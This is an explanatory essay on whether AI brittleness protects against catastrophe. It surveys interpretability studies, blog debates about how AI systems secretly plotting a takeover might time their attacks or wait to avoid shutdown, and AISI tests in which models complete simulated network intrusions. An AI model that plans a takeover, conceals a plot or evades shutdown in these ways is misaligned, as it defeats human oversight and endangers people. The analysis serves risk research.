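# Brittle heuristics as a safety margin against AI catastrophe

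## What does it mean that a capable system runs on heuristics and is brittle?

An AI system is brittle if its performance drops sharply in situations unlike those it was trained on. Some people think brittleness protects against AI catastrophe, meaning harm on a very large scale that is hard or impossible to reverse. They argue that a brittle system will fail in unfamiliar conditions before it can cause such harm. If they are right, brittleness provides a safety margin, a gap between what the system can bring about and what a catastrophe would require.

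The argument starts from how AI systems learn. Most are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Training runs the network on examples and adjusts those numbers until the outputs score well. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, learns from text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The training distribution is the range of situations in the examples and how often each occurs. Distribution shift is any change that makes the situations a system encounters later differ from the ones in its training examples.

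Training scores a network's outputs and leaves open how the network reaches them. It may learn heuristics, which are rules of thumb that give good results on familiar cases without a general procedure behind them. In subtraction, for example, a child who has learned the column method has a general procedure that works on three digits or three hundred. Someone else may get by on rules of thumb, such as that an even number minus an even number is even, or that two hundred and something minus sixty-odd is around 150. Computer scientists do not use the word "heuristic" as an insult. *Enhanced and Efficient Reasoning in Large Learning Models* (2026) points out that programmers use heuristics for problems where they believe no efficient method covers every case, and for problems where no method can, such as deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. The concern is that heuristics may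 fail when cases become less familiar.

Distribution shift can degrade a system's alignment as well as its skill. Alignment means acting as developers and users intend, including staying within permitted bounds. In principle, a system can lose either one under distribution shift while keeping the other.

### Subtraction by rules of thumb

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models with between 6 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers) do arithmetic. They used prompts such as "226 − 68 =", with no worked examples or room for intermediate steps. To find which components mattered, they ran a model on one prompt and replaced a single component's activity with its activity on an unrelated prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". If this changed the probability of the answer, the component contributed to the calculation.

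Nikankin and colleagues found that most components of Llama3-8B, the model they studied most closely, do very little in arithmetic. A handful of attention heads (parts that copy information from one place in the text to another) carry the two numbers and the operator to the final position, and layers in the second half of the network then produce the answer. In each of those layers, about 200 neurons, or 1.5 percent, are enough to get the arithmetic right. The researchers plotted each important neuron's activity across pairs of input numbers, and many of the plots show patterns a person can name. An automatic procedure matched 91 percent of the top neurons to at least one type of heuristic.

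When the model computes 226 − 68, attention heads first bring the inputs together. One neuron in layer 24 then becomes strongly active, as it does for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180. Its output raises the scores of numbers in that range, including 163 as well as the correct answer, 158. Other neurons respond to only one input, for instance when the first number is even, and many of these supply a feature to later layers without directly changing any answer's score. Each neuron that does affect the scores directly adds a little to some of them, and the model outputs the number with the highest total.

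A hypothetical example shows how such rough patterns can yield an exact answer. Suppose that, alongside the neuron for results from 150 to 180, a second neuron boosts results that end in 8 and a third boosts results from 130 to 160. Only 158 gets a boost from all three. The real model does this with hundreds of neurons, many of them imperfect. For example, a neuron that responds when the first number is even may not activate for some even numbers.

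The researchers confirmed that the model relies on these neurons by switching off every neuron of one heuristic type. Accuracy on the sums that fit the type fell by 29 points on average, from 95 percent, and by less on other sums. A partial drop makes sense if several unrelated heuristics support each answer. The sums the model got wrong had slightly more matching heuristics than the ones it got right, but their combined push toward the correct number was a little weaker. The comparison used 50 sums of each kind and the difference was small, so it is at most a hint about why the model makes errors.

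The experiment shows that the model uses heuristics, but not that they are brittle, because every prompt stayed within the range of numbers that the model handles as single tokens (up to 1,000 for Llama3-8B) and nothing in the experiment resembled a distribution shift.

By contrast, one very small network did learn a general procedure. It was trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), the network treats each number as an angle on a circle and adds the angles, so the sum wraps around automatically. On a single circle, the neighbours of the right answer also score high, so the network runs the same addition on several circles that turn at different speeds.

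Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) claim in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that full-sized language models do something similar. They examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, both also in the earlier study, and a close relative of Llama3-8B. In all three, numbers lie along a helix, which combines a line for size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps, and the models add by rotating it. Destroying the helix in GPT-J hurt its addition about as much as destroying the whole representation of the number. Yet GPT-J correctly added numbers below 100 only 80.5 percent of the time. If the helix account is correct, a model can have a general procedure and still miss a fifth of easy sums, so errors alone are poor evidence of heuristics.

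The two accounts are more alike than their titles suggest. A circle that repeats every 10 steps picks out the last digit, and so does a neuron that favours results ending in 8. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) still treats the question as disputed, with evidence on both sides. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) adds a reason why it may have no single answer. When each number is one token, several strategies work, and the representation a network learns varies with the optimizer, the routine that adjusts the network's weights during training.

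### Taxi routes and the missing street map

Brittleness is easier to see in a study of taxi rides. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) used records of taxi pickups and drop-offs in Manhattan to build routes between such points. Each route consisted of an origin, a destination and a series of directions such as north, northwest and east. The researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next turn from this data, which contained no map. One set of routes followed the shortest paths, a second followed the shortest paths after the researchers had randomly altered the street lengths, and a third wandered at random.

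The models did very well by ordinary standards. On origin-destination pairs that were not in the training data, 96 to 99 percent of their routes were drivable, and the model trained on shortest paths found the shortest route 97 percent of the time.

Vafa and colleagues then drew the street map that a model's routes implied, adding a false street only when a route could not be drawn on real ones. The map had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and flyovers across other streets. As a check, they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to Manhattan.

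Finally, the researchers tested detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal turn that still left a route to the destination. The table gives the share of rides that stayed drivable.

| Rides in training | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest paths, altered lengths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
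| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

A one-in-a-hundred chance of a forced turn lowered the shortest-paths model's score by 30 points. The model was brittle because it was near-perfect on familiar rides but much less reliable after a change that a human driver could easily handle. The model in the bottom row coped best in the same experiment, yet the published picture of the impossible map came from that model.

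Two years later, *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) found a good street map inside the random-walks model. Beckmann and colleagues could read the taxi's position from the model's internal activity with at least 90 percent accuracy for 99.6 percent of intersections. When they edited that activity to place the taxi at a different intersection, the next move was usually right for the new spot. The model goes wrong because it loses its place on the map. Thousands of intersections share a small internal space, and their representations overlap. The signal for the current position weakens when a ride has already been long and the goal is still far off. Both conditions held in 0.1 percent of states in familiar rides and 5.4 percent in the test. The test rides began a median of 32 moves from the goal, against 9 in training. Even so, only 8.5 percent of them included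 an impossible move. When Beckmann and colleagues kept reinforcing the correct position from outside, that fell to 2.7 percent.

The same readout worked for only 12.7 percent of the shortest-paths model's intersections, and the model completed no rides in a detour test that forced it to take the turns it rated least likely. So the 2024 conclusion that a map was missing holds for this model but not for the other. Ordinary rides don't reveal this difference, because both models do well on them.

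Part of the fragility also came from too little training. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on six passes through the random-walk data instead of one. With three quarters of the turns replaced, 85 percent of its rides were still drivable. That rose to 95 percent when the transformer was also trained to predict its own next internal state. They tested on different pairs of origin and destination, so these results are only loosely comparable with the 74 percent.

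There has been a similar debate about physics. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to output the force on each planet and searched for the formula that best described its answers. Five samples of solar systems gave five different nonsensical formulas instead of Newton's law, and they concluded that the model had learned piecemeal heuristics. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced much of this to design choices. The original set-up had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network had to learn which bins were adjacent. With continuous coordinates and some noise in the training inputs, a transformer learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler did. When they also restricted it to the most recent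 positions, it came to represent forces, as in Newton's theory.

These are all small networks on narrow tasks, and the early conclusions about them have not held up well as general claims about transformers. The results still support the narrower claim that a network can score high on familiar cases whether or not it has learned a general procedure. Whether it learns one depends heavily on its training data and design.

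### Walking to the car wash

Heuristics are still visible in the large language models of 2026. In February 2026, a question spread on social media: the car wash is 50 metres away, should I walk or drive? Many chatbots recommended walking, which leaves the car at home. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put versions of the question to seven models whose internal probabilities they could read. Six of the seven preferred walking on all six phrasings.

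They then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and compared the car wash with a trip to a coffee shop, where walking a short way is sensible. In every model, the curves of answer against distance had the same shape for both trips. The need to bring the car should have settled the answer at every distance, but it only shifted the answer toward driving by a roughly constant amount. The models relied mostly on a rule of thumb, "near means walk", and the six that failed switched to driving only once the distance reached somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

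Stronger models did better. On 100 paired scenarios, Claude Opus 4.6 almost always chose correctly when a hidden requirement applied. But when the researchers edited the requirement out, it still acted as if the requirement applied in 18 percent of trials, compared with 10 percent for human raters. A habit of picking the cautious option would produce that pattern. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as the raters on the pairs, so the problem is not a fixed limit of language models, and several of the tested models now have successors.

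### Failing sometimes and failing always

A random failure may disappear when someone tries the same task again. For example, a driver who knows the city might miss a turn because a lorry hides the sign, then make the same trip without trouble the next day. A systematic failure recurs on every attempt because something the task needs is missing. A driver who relies on an old map that shows a demolished bridge will end up at the water every time.

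The two taxi models come close to this pair. The random-walks model has the map but occasionally loses track of its position. The software in that test sampled each turn from the model's probabilities, so another run of the same ride may come out right. The shortest-paths model lacks the map and fails every time under heavy detours.

Language models usually work by such random draws as well, which makes the distinction less clear. In the six failing models, Li and colleagues measured average preferences for walking that ranged from odds of about 9 to 1 to about a million to 1. At 9 to 1, about one draw in ten would produce the right answer, "drive". The failure is systematic for any practical purpose at a million to 1, although the right answer remains possible.

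A model may also seem to lack an ability because of the instructions around a question. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a small study, put the car-wash question to Claude Sonnet 4.6 twenty times under each of three sets of instructions. With a short scheme for structured reasoning, the model answered correctly all 20 times. With the same scheme inside a longer set of working instructions, it answered correctly 6 times, and with the scheme inside another such set, it never did. Someone who had tried only the last version would have concluded that the model could not answer the question. Twenty tries are also too few to show that a model never succeeds, since one that succeeds 14 percent of the time has about a one-in-twenty chance of failing all of them.

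A system's ability to do a task at all is different from its reliability, which is how often it succeeds. A single success shows that the system has the ability, but no number of failures quite proves that it doesn't, unless there is independent evidence that something necessary is missing, as there is for the shortest-paths model. Distribution shift can remove the ability, so that the system can't produce some outcomes however often it runs, or it can lower only the reliability, so that the same outcomes still happen but less often.

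## How is brittleness supposed to protect against catastrophe?

Few writers set out the whole argument from brittleness to safety. Parts of it appear in blog posts, their comments and some academic work, and different people rely on different parts. The combined argument has six premises.

1. An AI system's competence comes from heuristics fitted to its training distribution.
2. Any course of action that ends in catastrophe takes the system into situations unlike that training.
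3. The heuristics fail in those situations, and they will go on failing as systems improve.
4. The rare occasions on which they happen to work do not matter.
5. The failures themselves do little harm.
6. A system's skill does not outlast its good conduct, so a system that has begun to misbehave in unfamiliar conditions has also lost the competence to do much damage.

The argument depends mostly on the first three. The shortest-paths taxi model fits the pattern they describe, since it broke down under detours. On this view, an AI that tried to seize power or spread a disease would probably fail in the same way, because it would face many such disruptions.

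The argument needs a separate premise about luck because heuristics sometimes work by accident, and an irreversible harm may need to happen only once. The chance that a system succeeds by luck depends on how many steps the plan has and how many attempts there are. The argument also needs the premise that failures are harmless, because a system can do damage by breaking down, as the software running a power grid might in a freak storm.

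The last premise is less obvious. It rules out situations in which the system is still skilled but no longer behaves as intended, which would arise if good conduct gave way before skill did. The argument needs this premise because heuristics often fail only partially outside training, as they did in the random-walks taxi model. If they always failed completely, there would be no skill left to misuse.

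### Impossible, or only rarer, later or with warning

The strong conclusion, that catastrophe cannot happen, requires the heuristics to fail every time, in every future system, without serious harm. With weaker premises, brittleness may still make catastrophe rarer than it would be if systems handled unfamiliar situations well. It may delay catastrophe, because systems or their developers must first acquire whatever the systems lack. Or it may ensure that warnings come first, because clumsy attempts precede competent ones and give people a chance to respond.

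Any one of these weaker conclusions can be true without the others. A thirty-year delay would be very valuable, but it gives no protection after that. A lower chance of success per attempt may not reduce the overall chance if the number of attempts grows. The hope for warnings is also in tension with the claim that failures are harmless, since a harmless failure may not alarm anyone. Warnings would have to come from failures that are serious enough to frighten people but still survivable.

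### Bugs outside the job

A computational physicist who blogs as titotal has argued in several posts that flaws in AI systems make an AI takeover unlikely. The posts are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can attempt any intellectual task a person can. *The Leeroy Jenkins principle* (titotal, 2024) argues that some entities at every known level of intelligence act like fools at least some of the time. Its examples include Isaac Newton, who spent years on alchemy, and Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry who became a creationist late in life. Another is ChatGPT, which summarised the interpretations of quantum mechanics correctly but contradicted itself about the energy of a falling elephant. That version of ChatGPT used GPT-3.5, a model several generations old, so the argument now depends more on the human examples.

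In earlier posts, titotal argued that flaws would last if they didn't hurt a system's performance at its job, because developers would have little reason to look for them. Bobby Fischer's conspiracy theories, for example, didn't harm his chess. Similarly, nobody will debug the geopolitical judgement of an AI built to make paperclips, so it may be excellent at manufacturing but very bad at conquest. A flawed system may also fail to repair itself, because it has to use its flawed reasoning to do so. A system that is almost certain the earth is flat will explain away new evidence with increasingly elaborate conspiracy theories.

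One reader complained that titotal used the word "bug" for everything from a program crash to a false belief, and titotal agreed that it would be better to treat them separately. The difference matters because a crash may be random, whereas a false belief probably causes systematic failures.

One reader summarized the argument as saying that neither an AGI's good conduct nor its ability to achieve its goals will carry over well to unfamiliar situations. titotal accepted the summary and added that imperfect competence might leave enough breathing room to get alignment good enough to avert extinction. That hope depends on the argument's last premise, that skill weakens before good conduct does or at a similar rate. The examples of foolish geniuses are not evidence either way, because they show only that skill has gaps.

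### "Debugged enough to be a threat"

The most direct objection came from a reader who commented that an AI's first version may well be a mess, but a version that runs well enough to do anything has been debugged enough to be a threat. Developers also release new versions faster than societies recognise a new danger. In the board game Go, programs took only months to go from beating some good players to being clearly better than the best living one. If other skills follow the same course, there could be very little time when an AI is dangerous enough to notice but still weak enough to defeat.

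In reply, titotal described two thresholds: the competence an AI needs to escape and attack, and the competence it needs to defeat humanity. If the second is much higher, many versions will fall between them, and the early ones will attack first. A program can practise Go by playing against itself at machine speed. Driving has taken far longer to master because cars meet freak events on real roads, and titotal expects most tasks in a takeover to resemble driving. The reader still doubted that the thresholds were far apart, and neither side offered a way to measure the distance.

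A second objection was that a capable system would know its own weaknesses. titotal had written that a robot could not do a backflip on its first try, however many backflipping manuals it had read. A reader agreed, but argued that the system, knowing this, would choose a plan without backflips or persuade someone to train it to do them. titotal answered that every plan of this size contains some equivalent of a backflip. There is no training set for running a secret worldwide conspiracy, and such a plan depends on many people who are hard to predict, so at some point the system has to gamble.

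Another commenter traced the disagreement to whether the system could safely wait. A patient system could avoid every step it might get wrong until it had become good enough to take it. titotal thinks waiting would be too risky for the system, because people might discover it or shut it down, or a rival AI with different goals might act first. On this account, brittleness protects people only if something forces the system to act before it is ready.

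titotal also made a concession that has become more important. An AI trained across a huge number of fields would be far more likely to succeed at a takeover than one trained for a single purpose, such as solving maths problems. The paperclip example depends on narrow training, and large language models learn from text on nearly every subject. Developers also have commercial reasons to train them directly in planning, persuasion and computer security, which puts pressure on the premise that catastrophe lies outside their training. titotal maintained that any method of training would still leave gaps.

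### The worst forecaster attacks first

*The Leeroy Jenkins principle* takes its name from a video-game character who charges in while his team is still planning and gets everyone killed. The post simulates time pressure. In the simulation, a thousand AI systems are secretly planning to take over. Each estimates how many years' worth of resources it needs for an 80 percent chance of winning, then attacks when that time is up. The right answer is 10 years. The estimates average 10, with a standard deviation of 2, so about two thirds of them fall between 8 and 12.

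Most of these systems are decent forecasters, but the most overconfident one attacks first. Over many runs of the simulation, the most common time for the first attack was about 3.8 years. With ten systems, it came at about 7.5 years, which was still almost always too early. The first attacker had a decent chance of being ready only in titotal's runs with three systems.

Each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, so if the systems' errors are independent, the chance that none is too low halves with every added system. It is 1 in 8 for three systems, 1 in 1,024 for ten, and effectively zero for a thousand. But copies of one model, or models trained on much the same text, may all be wrong in the same direction, and then the chance for a thousand systems is closer to that for a handful of independent ones.

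In a second version, developers release the systems over five years. Over that period, the preparation time a system actually needs falls from 10 years to 1, and the forecasts become more accurate. Across 10,000 runs, the median first attack came after 1.7 years and was 7.6 years premature. The early systems are worse at judging their chances, and they also have the first opportunity to attack.

titotal also found settings in which the warning never comes. If releases stretch over 50 years and the time needed falls from 100 years to 1, even the overconfident early systems are still preparing when a later one arrives that can win quickly and knows it. With a starting figure of 70 years instead of 100, the first attack is premature again. By titotal's account, the AI side wins if capability improves quickly and the early errors are not too large. titotal thinks this unlikely, and adds that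 the longer preparation would at least give people more time to discover a plot. The post also concedes that its reasoning fails if an AI goes from harmless to overwhelming in a very short time.

A premature attack could still succeed, however. In the simulation, an attack is premature if it has less than an 80 percent chance of success, and the model doesn't determine how much less. If the chance falls steeply with each year the attack comes early, the first attack is a warning, but if it falls gently, the first attack may be the catastrophe. One objection titotal considers is that a cautious AI would wait until it was 99.999 percent sure. In reply, titotal grants that some might, but argues that one reckless system is enough to raise the alarm, such as an AI that values victory so highly that it attacks on a million-to-one chance.

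All this supports the conclusion that warnings would come before a catastrophe, but not the premise that failures are harmless, which titotal rejects outright. In the post's sketch of a possible future, a failed attempt at a supervirus kills several thousand people before governments ban most AI development. Even a programmable calculator could kill billions, titotal says, if someone connected it to nuclear launch systems.

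In this account, the protection comes mostly from how people react to failed rebellions by AIs. An earlier post by titotal imagines a world where one AI in a million is friendly and one in a billion could take over the world, so nearly all are hostile and beatable. Each wave of failed rebellions leads to new rules and more safety research, until half of all new systems are friendly. Meanwhile, the share capable of a takeover stays at one in a billion because closer monitoring offsets the growth in computing power. titotal chose these numbers for illustration. The story would end differently if people reacted slowly or monitoring fell behind.

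### Inventions take trial and error

A separate argument reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that AI systems are foolish. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on AI risk, sketched how a very intelligent AI might kill everyone. The AI emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order and persuades someone to mix the products. The mixture forms a tiny factory, which builds microscopic machines that spread through the air and kill everyone at the same moment. *Contra EY*, a reply posted on the forum LessWrong that June, objects that the plan rests on an unstated assumption that all of it would work without the trial and error that human inventors need.

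*Contra EY* argues that an AI would need 30 years or more to develop self-replicating killer machines, because technologies with little earlier work behind them take a long time. It took 27 years to get from the Wright brothers' first efforts to a mass-produced aeroplane, 63 years from an early working submarine to one that sank a warship, and 36 years from the first synthetic messenger RNA to a mass-produced vaccine based on it. Projects that drew on decades of earlier work went much faster. Lockheed designed and built the P-80 jet fighter in 143 days, and Moderna had a first batch of its Covid vaccine 45 days after scientists sequenced the virus. However fast an AI thinks, it would also depend on human hands for every experiment until it had such machines or good robots.

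An AI that wanted to survive would also have to automate the supply chain for computers before removing the people who run it. Even an ordinary pencil takes loggers, miners, railways and power stations to make, and the supply chain for computers is far more elaborate. An AI that did not care about its own survival could skip this step. *Contra EY* lists options for such an AI, such as provoking a nuclear war or designing a supervirus, and argues that each is either something people could already do or something that would again take decades of development.

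Other critics of takeover scenarios have extended the point to science in general. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, mastered Go in about a day by playing against itself. But Go has fixed rules, a fully visible board and a clear winner. Scientific research cannot be done through self-play in the same way, because someone has to run experiments to get the missing information. Large engineering projects are slow for similar reasons. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years from initial design to production at scale.

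If this is right, it supports the second and third premises without relying on heuristics, because even a system with perfect general procedures would lack the data for an invention nobody has made. But this support is limited, because trial and error turns failures into knowledge. The need for trial and error stops a hostile system only if the failed trials take too much time or expose the system. A laboratory that willingly ran the experiments, believing them to be ordinary research, would remove much of the obstacle.

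*Contra EY* forecasts that AGI will arrive around 2040, spend decades persuading people to hand over supply chains and run its experiments, and then destroy humanity. The post therefore argues that brittleness would delay catastrophe, and it explicitly gives up the stronger claim that brittleness would prevent it.

Readers disputed the length of the delay. One agreed that an AGI would need a lot of trial and error but doubted that it would be as slow as people are, especially if people cooperated. Another argued that the historical intervals reflect neglect as well as difficulty. Few people worked on submarines for much of those 63 years, and engineers had to wait for better materials. An AI could also start from the physics and biology people have already worked out. These objections make thirty years look more like a guess than a minimum, but they don't address the point that some facts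 come only from experiment.

### A claim that capability stops short

*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, starts from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Anyone who expects humanity to survive has to reject one of these premises, which leaves four "survival stories". In two of them, AI systems never become extremely powerful, either because the science proves too hard (a technical plateau) or because humanity bans such powerful systems (a cultural plateau). In the other two, extremely powerful systems do arrive, but their goals keep them from destroying us (alignment), or people reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones (oversight).

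The strong brittleness argument is a technical plateau story, in which AI capability stops short of danger because systems that rely on heuristics never become capable enough outside their training. The philosophers cite the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus as a prominent proponent of this general outlook. People who hold it think that making language models larger will not give them the ability to plan, and that AGI would need fundamentally new designs.

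Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne raise three difficulties. First, AI systems could help improve AI systems, which would accelerate progress. Second, millions of human-level systems in charge of much of the economy and its weapons could be a threat even without superintelligence. Third, past gains from adding computing power suggest that human-level systems are on the way. The second difficulty is a particular problem for the brittleness argument, because the danger could come from how much people had handed over to AI systems, even if each system did only familiar work.

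They define survival as lasting a few thousand years, and they remark that doubts about scaling up language models may bear more on the next few decades. A real weakness in one type of network today is not necessarily a permanent barrier. The plateau, as they define it, must last that long and be low enough to rule out systems that would let a terrorist group destroy humanity, and a human group can supply judgement where the machine's heuristics fail. Anyone worried about catastrophes smaller than the end of humanity needs the plateau to be lower still.

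titotal's hope for warnings belongs with the cultural plateau. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe accidents as one path to a ban, because they could convince people of the danger and give rival governments an obvious point on which to agree. Small accidents are likely but probably won't persuade anyone, while large ones would persuade people but are less likely to happen. The accident would also have to be clearly the AI's doing, and hard to prevent with a small change to the system. Brittle failures often look fixable. If a system fails because of an unusual input, its developer can add similar inputs to the next round of training and declare the problem solved.

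Writers use the term "warning shot" differently. titotal uses it for a failed attack that alerts people. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a LessWrong post, uses it for events that could persuade people who are still waiting for more evidence, often by doing harm short of an existential disaster. It treats whether such events do persuade people as a separate question. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence would give no warning because it would not make clumsy mistakes, so any disaster that served as one would almost have to come from a much dumber AI. titotal also expects the first attack to come from a weaker system, but disagrees with the page about whether people would stop in time. titotal finds it absurd to suppose that humanity would survive several attempts at world conquest and carry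 on as before.

### Unreliable systems and cautious users

More recent sceptics have put less weight on failed attacks and more on everyday unreliability. In *The "AI 2027" Scenario* (2025), Marcus discussed *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress runs out of control within a few years. He accepted its picture of "stumbling agents", AI systems that carry out tasks on their own but make many errors. He doubted that any reader would yet trust one to act for them without monitoring, and he found each later stage of the scenario less likely than the one before. His remark about trust described the agents of that time, so it is evidence against a fast timetable only if the errors persist.

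In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread through society as earlier technologies did. In slides of the same title, Narayanan stresses a "big gap between models and products" and warns that tests of a model do not show whether a product built on it is useful. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical reply, says the pair make good points about the gap between capability and reliability, and about how slowly AI spreads where safety is critical.

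Brittleness may also protect people by making users cautious. A hospital or an army that sees a system fail may refuse to put it in charge of anything dangerous. This protection depends more on the users' caution than on the system's heuristics, and it lasts only while the failures are visible and the users are able to refuse. It does little about a system that someone deploys recklessly or uses as a weapon.

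Narayanan and Kapoor do not treat unreliability as a guarantee against catastrophe. They want resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm, to be the overarching approach to catastrophic risk, which would be unnecessary if catastrophe were impossible. They also warn that drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligent AI would make things worse. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of their claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that strict "speed limits" hold back its progress, and that people can contain the risk by controlling AI systems without aligning them. The first two concern how long people have to prepare. The third matters more for brittleness, because a system that loses its skill in unfamiliar situations is easier to control without alignment.

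## Are the tasks a catastrophe would need beyond today's systems?

The second premise, that catastrophe lies outside a system's training, seems to hold for a takeover as a whole, since no developer trains a system for that. It is less clear that it holds for the separate tasks involved. In a discussion of titotal's argument, one reader pointed out that companies will want AI systems to have many of the necessary skills, including planning, persuasion, computer security, engineering and running large organisations. The reader thought that taking control of humanity was much more like running a multinational than playing chess.

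Another reader replied that people learn all these skills too, but nobody is close to the best at all of them. AI systems would probably specialise in the same way, and a would-be conqueror would have to overcome specialised AI systems as well as people. The first reader doubted the comparison because a person usually gets better at one or two things in a year, whereas GPT-4 was better than GPT-3 at almost everything. A general-purpose system might overtake human specialists in every field, even if some other AI was better still in each.

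If the parts of a plan are familiar to today's systems, the premise that the plan is beyond them depends on whether they can carry out the whole. They may fail at the whole even if they can do the parts, because small errors add up over a long task and the system has to notice when an earlier step went wrong. A single missing part can also stop the plan. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reports that AI agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with single steps. Computer security is a good field for checking whether that is still true, because testers there have measured both the parts and the whole.

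### A network attack in 32 steps

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests separate skills with "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model has to find a weakness in a target system and retrieve a hidden item. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level challenges. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73 percent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

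AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines, to test whether a model can carry out a whole attack. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network and works alone. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts.

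AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack, The Last Ones, in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower, a second simulated attack that the earlier version had never completed, in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, later got the best result on The Last Ones, ahead of Claude Mythos 5.

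Completing the whole 20-hour attack was harder than solving separate security tasks. AISI also has a set of these separate tasks, six of which would take an expert at least eight hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. But even the newer version failed 4 of its 10 attempts at the whole attack.

The failures were probably not spread evenly over the steps. If each of the 32 steps had the same independent risk of failure, 3 completions in 10 attempts would mean a success rate of about 96 percent per step, and the failed attempts would have stopped after about 12 steps on average. The overall average was 22 steps, so the earlier version's seven failed attempts must have averaged nearly 18. That fits a model that reliably completes the easier steps but struggles with a few hard ones. However, ten attempts are too few to be sure, and some may have ended only because AISI stopped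 each attempt at 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview was still making progress up to that limit.

The Last Ones was an easy target in other ways. It had no defenders or defensive software, and a model was not penalized for setting off alarms. Its builders had also planted weaknesses for the model to find. Someone who believes the second premise could say that this made the exercise a long puzzle of a familiar kind, and that a network without a prepared solution would be a fairer test.

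AISI has since run that test, using a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, described in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, despite its lead on The Last Ones. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that two newer OpenAI models did, GPT-6.2 Astra in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11, leaving out one run that an infrastructure problem cut short. The median successful run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

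AISI observed the models forming hypotheses, designing experiments to test them and combining what they learned from different systems, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). None of AISI's earlier simulations had produced this behaviour. If the models had relied on rules of thumb that work only on prepared puzzles, they should have failed here. Computer networks in general are probably familiar to these models. But anyone who explains the result that way accepts the reply that the parts are familiar, and can no longer hope that a new arrangement of familiar parts is enough to make the models fail.

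The result has important limits. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI intended. The network was small, with automated protection but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. Help Net Security reported that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own. AI agents had broken into real organisations during tests earlier in 2026.

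Breaking into one network falls far short of a catastrophe, which would probably require an attacker to do lasting damage in many places while people fight back. For attacks on computers, though, the second premise is now weak. The remaining obstacles to a catastrophe are mostly scale and active defence, and neither is clearly unfamiliar in the way that makes heuristics fail.

### Measuring tasks by the time they take people

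A year-long plan is much longer than a 20-hour attack, so it would help to know how an AI's chance of success changes as tasks get longer. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced a measure called the time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs an AI agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50 percent, and the 80 percent horizon is the shorter length at which it is 80 percent.

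A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard a task the agent can do, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The horizon also doesn't cover all two-hour tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the test tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and computer security, with clear instructions and results that a program can check. The people METR timed were new to each task, like a freelancer on the first day, and would have been faster on a job they knew.

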